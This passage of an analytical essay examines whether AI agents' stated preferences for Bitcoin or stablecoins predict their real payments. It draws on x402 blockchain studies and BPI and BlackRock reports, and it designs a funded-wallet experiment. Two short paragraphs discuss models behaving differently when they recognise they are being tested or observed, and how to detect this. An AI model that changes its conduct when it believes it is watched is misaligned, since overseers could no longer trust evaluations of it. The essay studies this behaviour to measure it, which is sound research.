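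If monetary preferences behave like the values tested in *Knowing But Not Doing*, rewording will change what an agent says it prefers more than how it transfers money. A phrase such as "censorship resistance" might then change the agent's answer but have little effect on how it pays invoices.

Research on product choices suggests another reason why a model's stated preferences may not match what it does when deployed. The models Chu and Hou tested relied on a brand's name when products were otherwise equal, but rarely when a rival product was better. Abstract questions about money resemble choices between equal products because they leave out most of the differences between the options. A deployed agent sees fees, deadlines and the currency on the invoice, so its options are rarely equal. A preference might therefore determine most of a model's answers in a test but have little effect on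 the payments it makes.

Experiments with shopping agents, such as the one in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, infer preferences from purchases instead of from what the model says. The same approach works for money if the researcher varies the fees and the starting balance at random. The choice should also have a consequence, as it did for Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' models. For example, the researcher could require the agent to pay next week's bills from whatever it bought this week.

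"Predict" can mean two things when researchers compare answers with actions. Suppose three imaginary models give these results:

| Model | Savings answers that choose Bitcoin | Surplus the agent moves into Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 5% |

The correlation between the answers and the transfers is 0.98, so the answers predict very well which model will buy the most Bitcoin. But the average answer is 57% and the average transfer is 17%, so a demand forecast based on the answers would be more than three times too high. A study should report both the correlation and the difference between the two averages.

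A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A question about 100,000 "units of value" with no bank, employer or bills looks like an exercise, and a model might answer it as one. Researchers would need to measure how much this affects monetary choices. Gema and colleagues warned models that someone would monitor their reasoning, and the warning made little difference to the gap they measured. This is some evidence that awareness of being observed can have little effect, but those models weren't handling money.

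### What payment records show

The largest public record of possible agent payments comes from x402, a protocol developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It uses the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". When a program requests something from a website, such as data, the site replies with a price. The program then signs a payment authorisation. A company called a facilitator checks it, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee, all without a person reviewing the individual payment.

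An ordinary script can make the same payments, and the blockchain records them identically. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to tell the two apart for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. The analysis covers 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, made since May 2025 on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million that looked like commerce.

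Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The permissive test counted any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the screened commerce (about $150,000) by the strict test and 7.5% (about $1.9 million) by the permissive one. Hodge estimates that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which fits the strict test much better.

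The requirement that amounts vary is debatable. Hodge assumes that a real agent tries different services, while a script keeps paying one price to one seller. But an agent with a single job, such as checking a weather service every hour, would also pay the same price each time. Hodge acknowledges that the test may therefore undercount agents.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, looked for fake trading by checking whether the money reached anyone other than the payer. They grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same unusual source had funded them, and traced where the money went. The usual signs of fake trading, such as automation, regular timing and identical amounts, don't work here because real agents also make automatic payments of a fixed fraction of a cent.

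A study of 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 sorted them into three groups. In 21.2% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The remaining 15.0% went to recipients outside any group the study identified, although some may have had links that the data didn't reveal. Payments within a linked group aren't necessarily fraudulent, since a company that manages wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. But they don't show that independent buyers are using the system.

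| Measure | Hodge, three blockchains | Ling and colleagues, Base only |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 198.9 million | 136.7 million |
| Total value | $52.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Value left after removing suspect payments | $25.6 million | $20.3 million |
| Lowest estimate of what the study looked for | About $0.15 million from likely agents | $0.19 million to services the researchers could name |

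The bottom figures are similar, but one measures who paid and the other measures who received the money. They also cover some of the same payments, so they don't independently confirm each other. The two studies do show that the number of payments is a poor measure of agents' activity. An operator can create millions of payments at almost no cost to itself because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

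Agents also had few places to spend money. The main x402 catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but only 811 distinct addresses for paying them. Of these addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. About half of the websites in the catalogue still requested payment when the researchers checked.

News reports often credit the whole total to AI. According to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, a German article on a study by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, AI agents made 138 million payments on Base. The median time between funding a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that people now set up wallets specifically for x402. But someone who creates thousands of wallets to inflate the count would also start using them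 quickly, so the shorter delay can't distinguish agents from scripts.

### Why heavy stablecoin use would not confirm a preference

Hodge placed no restriction on the currency and found that one stablecoin, USDC, accounted for 99.6% of the value on x402. This seems to match BPI's finding that models prefer stablecoins for payments, but Hodge also found that nearly every seller in the catalogue asks for USDC, so an agent usually has to pay in USDC to get the data.

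Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, 990 of them to sellers that accept only USDC. Even if it chose Bitcoin for the other ten, 99% of its payments would be in USDC. Only those ten payments reveal anything about its preference, and only if the payment options cost about the same. For the same reason, the lack of Bitcoin payments on x402 isn't evidence against BPI's result.

The way a study counts payments can also hide the use of other currencies. Ling and colleagues identified payments on Base by a signal that the USDC contract produces, and counted only USDC transfers on Solana. That was sensible for measuring x402, but their data couldn't have shown a preference for any other currency. Dune reports that x402 now supports all ERC-20 tokens, the standard type on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Later records may therefore show more choice of currency if sellers start to accept those tokens.

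Payment records are even weaker evidence about saving. A wallet may hold USDC because the agent needs it for the next purchase or because the operator recently deposited it. To identify a savings preference, a researcher would need to find money that the agent didn't expect to spend soon and know that the agent was allowed to convert it.

Agents might also use stablecoins heavily for reasons unrelated to a model's preferences, such as the cost of making small payments by card. wallstreet-online reports that more than 87% of the x402 payments Chainalysis studied were for ten cents or less, and that card fees often make such payments uneconomic. An operator who compared those costs would choose stablecoins whatever the model preferred.

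### From BPI's answers to forecasts of demand

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, used BPI's results in a 2026 paper on payments by AI agents. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why BlackRock Thinks AI Agents Could Run On Stablecoins And Bitcoin*, the paper found in them "a potential AI-native monetary architecture", with stablecoins for transactions and Bitcoin as a store of value. BlackRock adds that the results "reflect simulated model responses rather than observed agent behavior". That caveat accurately describes the study, and the word "potential" is appropriate.

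The case for stablecoins in BlackRock's paper doesn't depend much on BPI. BlackRock argues that their steady price makes costs and settlement more predictable for agents, which would appeal to an operator even if models had no preference. According to Business Today's *BlackRock sees AI agents creating a new economy for stablecoins*, BlackRock also expects cryptocurrency networks to suit frequent, small purchases such as data and computing time, but stresses that agent payments are still limited. As Asianet Newsable describes it, the paper gives no comparable reason for an operator to want its agent to save in Bitcoin, so the Bitcoin half of the proposed architecture depends more on the models' answers.

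The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) went further in its first report than in its follow-up. One heading in the first report reads "AI Agents Will Demand Bitcoin Infrastructure". Below it, BPI writes more cautiously that the findings suggest growing demand for Bitcoin payment systems, for ways to hold Bitcoin without an intermediary, and for Lightning. BPI repeats that text in its press release. In the follow-up, BPI states that the study "does not observe agents spending or saving actual money" and concludes only that agents "could use" stablecoins for daily transactions and Bitcoin for savings.

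The follow-up's wording is much easier to defend. Getting from the answers to the forecast requires assuming that agents will have money left over, that operators will let them choose its form, and that the agents will have access to Bitcoin and choose as the models answered. The study tested none of these assumptions. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says it gave the models "genuine monetary optionality", but a prompt that leaves the choice open doesn't give a model any of the instruments.

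BPI's own data also fit only part of the forecast. A preference for saving in Bitcoin could create demand for secure ways to hold it. But Lightning is for payments, and the models preferred stablecoins for payments. In the follow-up, they chose stablecoins in 602 of the 819 payment answers, so they chose Bitcoin in at most 26.5%, down from 36.0% in the original study. If the answers did predict demand, they would predict less demand for Bitcoin payments than BPI's first report implied.

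Future growth in agents' use of Bitcoin wouldn't necessarily confirm the forecast either. Companies that believe the forecast may add Bitcoin to their agents' wallets, and agents may then use Bitcoin because it's available. To show that the models' preferences caused the growth, a researcher would need to compare agents that had the same access to Bitcoin but ran on models with different stated preferences.

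### A test with a funded wallet

A test closer to deployment would give an agent money and ordinary work, then record its transfers. The agent could manage a small company's accounts for a month, starting with $2,000. It would have to pay eight invoices, record three payments from customers and reconcile the books. The invoices would exceed the customers' payments by about $1,200, so about $800 would be left over. The prompt would not include a question about which kind of money the agent prefers.

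The agent can use four instruments, whose costs and main properties appear in its tools:

| Instrument | Cost of converting into it | Cost per payment | Other stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar bank account | 0.2% | $0.25 | Insured, no interest |
| Dollar stablecoin | 0.2% | $0.01 | The issuer can freeze it, no interest |
| Bitcoin | 0.2% | $0.10 | Price varies, no issuer |
| Treasury bill fund | 0.2% | Can't be used for payments | Pays 4% a year, available the next day |

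Every supplier accepts the bank transfer, the stablecoin and Bitcoin, so the agent can choose any of them. Conversion costs are equal at first. The researcher can later raise the cost of converting into Bitcoin until the agent stops buying it, which shows how much extra the agent will pay to use Bitcoin.

The operator's instructions vary between runs. One version describes the tasks without mentioning the form of the money. Another adds "Store any surplus until next quarter", and a third adds "Keep all funds in dollars, in the bank." The third version tests whether the agent follows a clear instruction. If an agent with a strong stated preference for Bitcoin always does, the preference makes no difference for operators who give such instructions.

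Agents may simply leave money where they find it, so half the runs should start with the $2,000 in the bank and half with it in Bitcoin. Suppose an agent actively reconsiders where to keep the surplus in a share a of the runs, and then chooses Bitcoin with probability p. In the other runs, it leaves the surplus in its original form. The shares of runs that end with the surplus in Bitcoin are then

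started in dollars: b₁ = a × p

started in Bitcoin: b₂ = (1 − a) + a × p

which gives a = 1 − (b₂ − b₁) and p = b₁ / a.

If b₁ is 12% and b₂ is 72%, the agent reconsiders in 40% of runs and chooses Bitcoin in 30% of those. A researcher who ran only the version starting in Bitcoin would report that agents keep 72% of their surpluses in Bitcoin, even though most of that figure comes from inertia. The formulas assume that the starting instrument doesn't affect how often the agent reconsiders or what it then chooses. The researcher can check this in the agent's transfer log. If agents usually sell a starting balance in Bitcoin immediately but never move one in dollars, the assumption is wrong, and the researcher should report the two results separately.

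Three versions of the instructions and two starting balances make six combinations. With 40 tasks, each with a different company and set of invoices, each model needs 240 runs. Writing 40 tasks is better than repeating ten tasks four times, just as new scenarios add more than repeated answers. If Bitcoin's share of the surplus varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error for each combination is about 13 points. That is enough to detect a large effect, but detecting a smaller one would require more tasks.

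In separate sessions, the researcher asks the same model version where a company in this position should keep its surplus, once with BPI's system prompt and once with a neutral one. The researcher can then compare the answers with the transfers for each model. If the answers under the neutral prompt predict the transfers but those under BPI's prompt don't, the wording of BPI's prompt is probably the reason for the mismatch.

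Real money makes the test more convincing but limits the sums, and a model may take more risk with $800 than with $80,000. The researcher can run the test with a real balance of $800, then repeat it with simulated balances of $800 and $80,000. Comparing the real and simulated $800 shows whether using real money changes the model's behavior, and comparing the two simulated balances shows whether the amount changes it. Real wallets need a spending cap and a list of permitted recipients, so that an error can't send money to a stranger.

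To check whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, the researcher can add a line to half the simulated runs saying that the accounts are part of an evaluation. If the transfers are the same with and without the line, either recognition has little effect or the model had recognised the test anyway. A reasoning model's written reasoning may help to distinguish these, since it may include a remark that the suppliers look fictional. The researcher should fix unrealistic details that come up often and rerun those tasks.

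Suppose agents with the open instruction to store the surplus choose Bitcoin much more often than the Treasury bill fund, from both starting balances, in most of the 40 tasks and despite a modest extra fee. That would support the claim that these model versions buy Bitcoin when an operator gives them money, access and an open instruction. If they also do so with no instruction about the surplus, the claim is stronger, because it would extend to operators who never considered what to do with it. If they leave the money where it started, the operator's default determines what they hold, even if the models strongly favour Bitcoin when asked.

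A claim about deployment also needs evidence from outside the laboratory. A company that already runs many agents could add the open instruction for a random half of them and compare the two groups' balances after a few months. The result would apply directly to that company's agents, with their real suppliers, approval rules and fees. To extend it to agents in general, someone would have to survey operators about how much money they leave to a model's judgment, which is d in the earlier formula.
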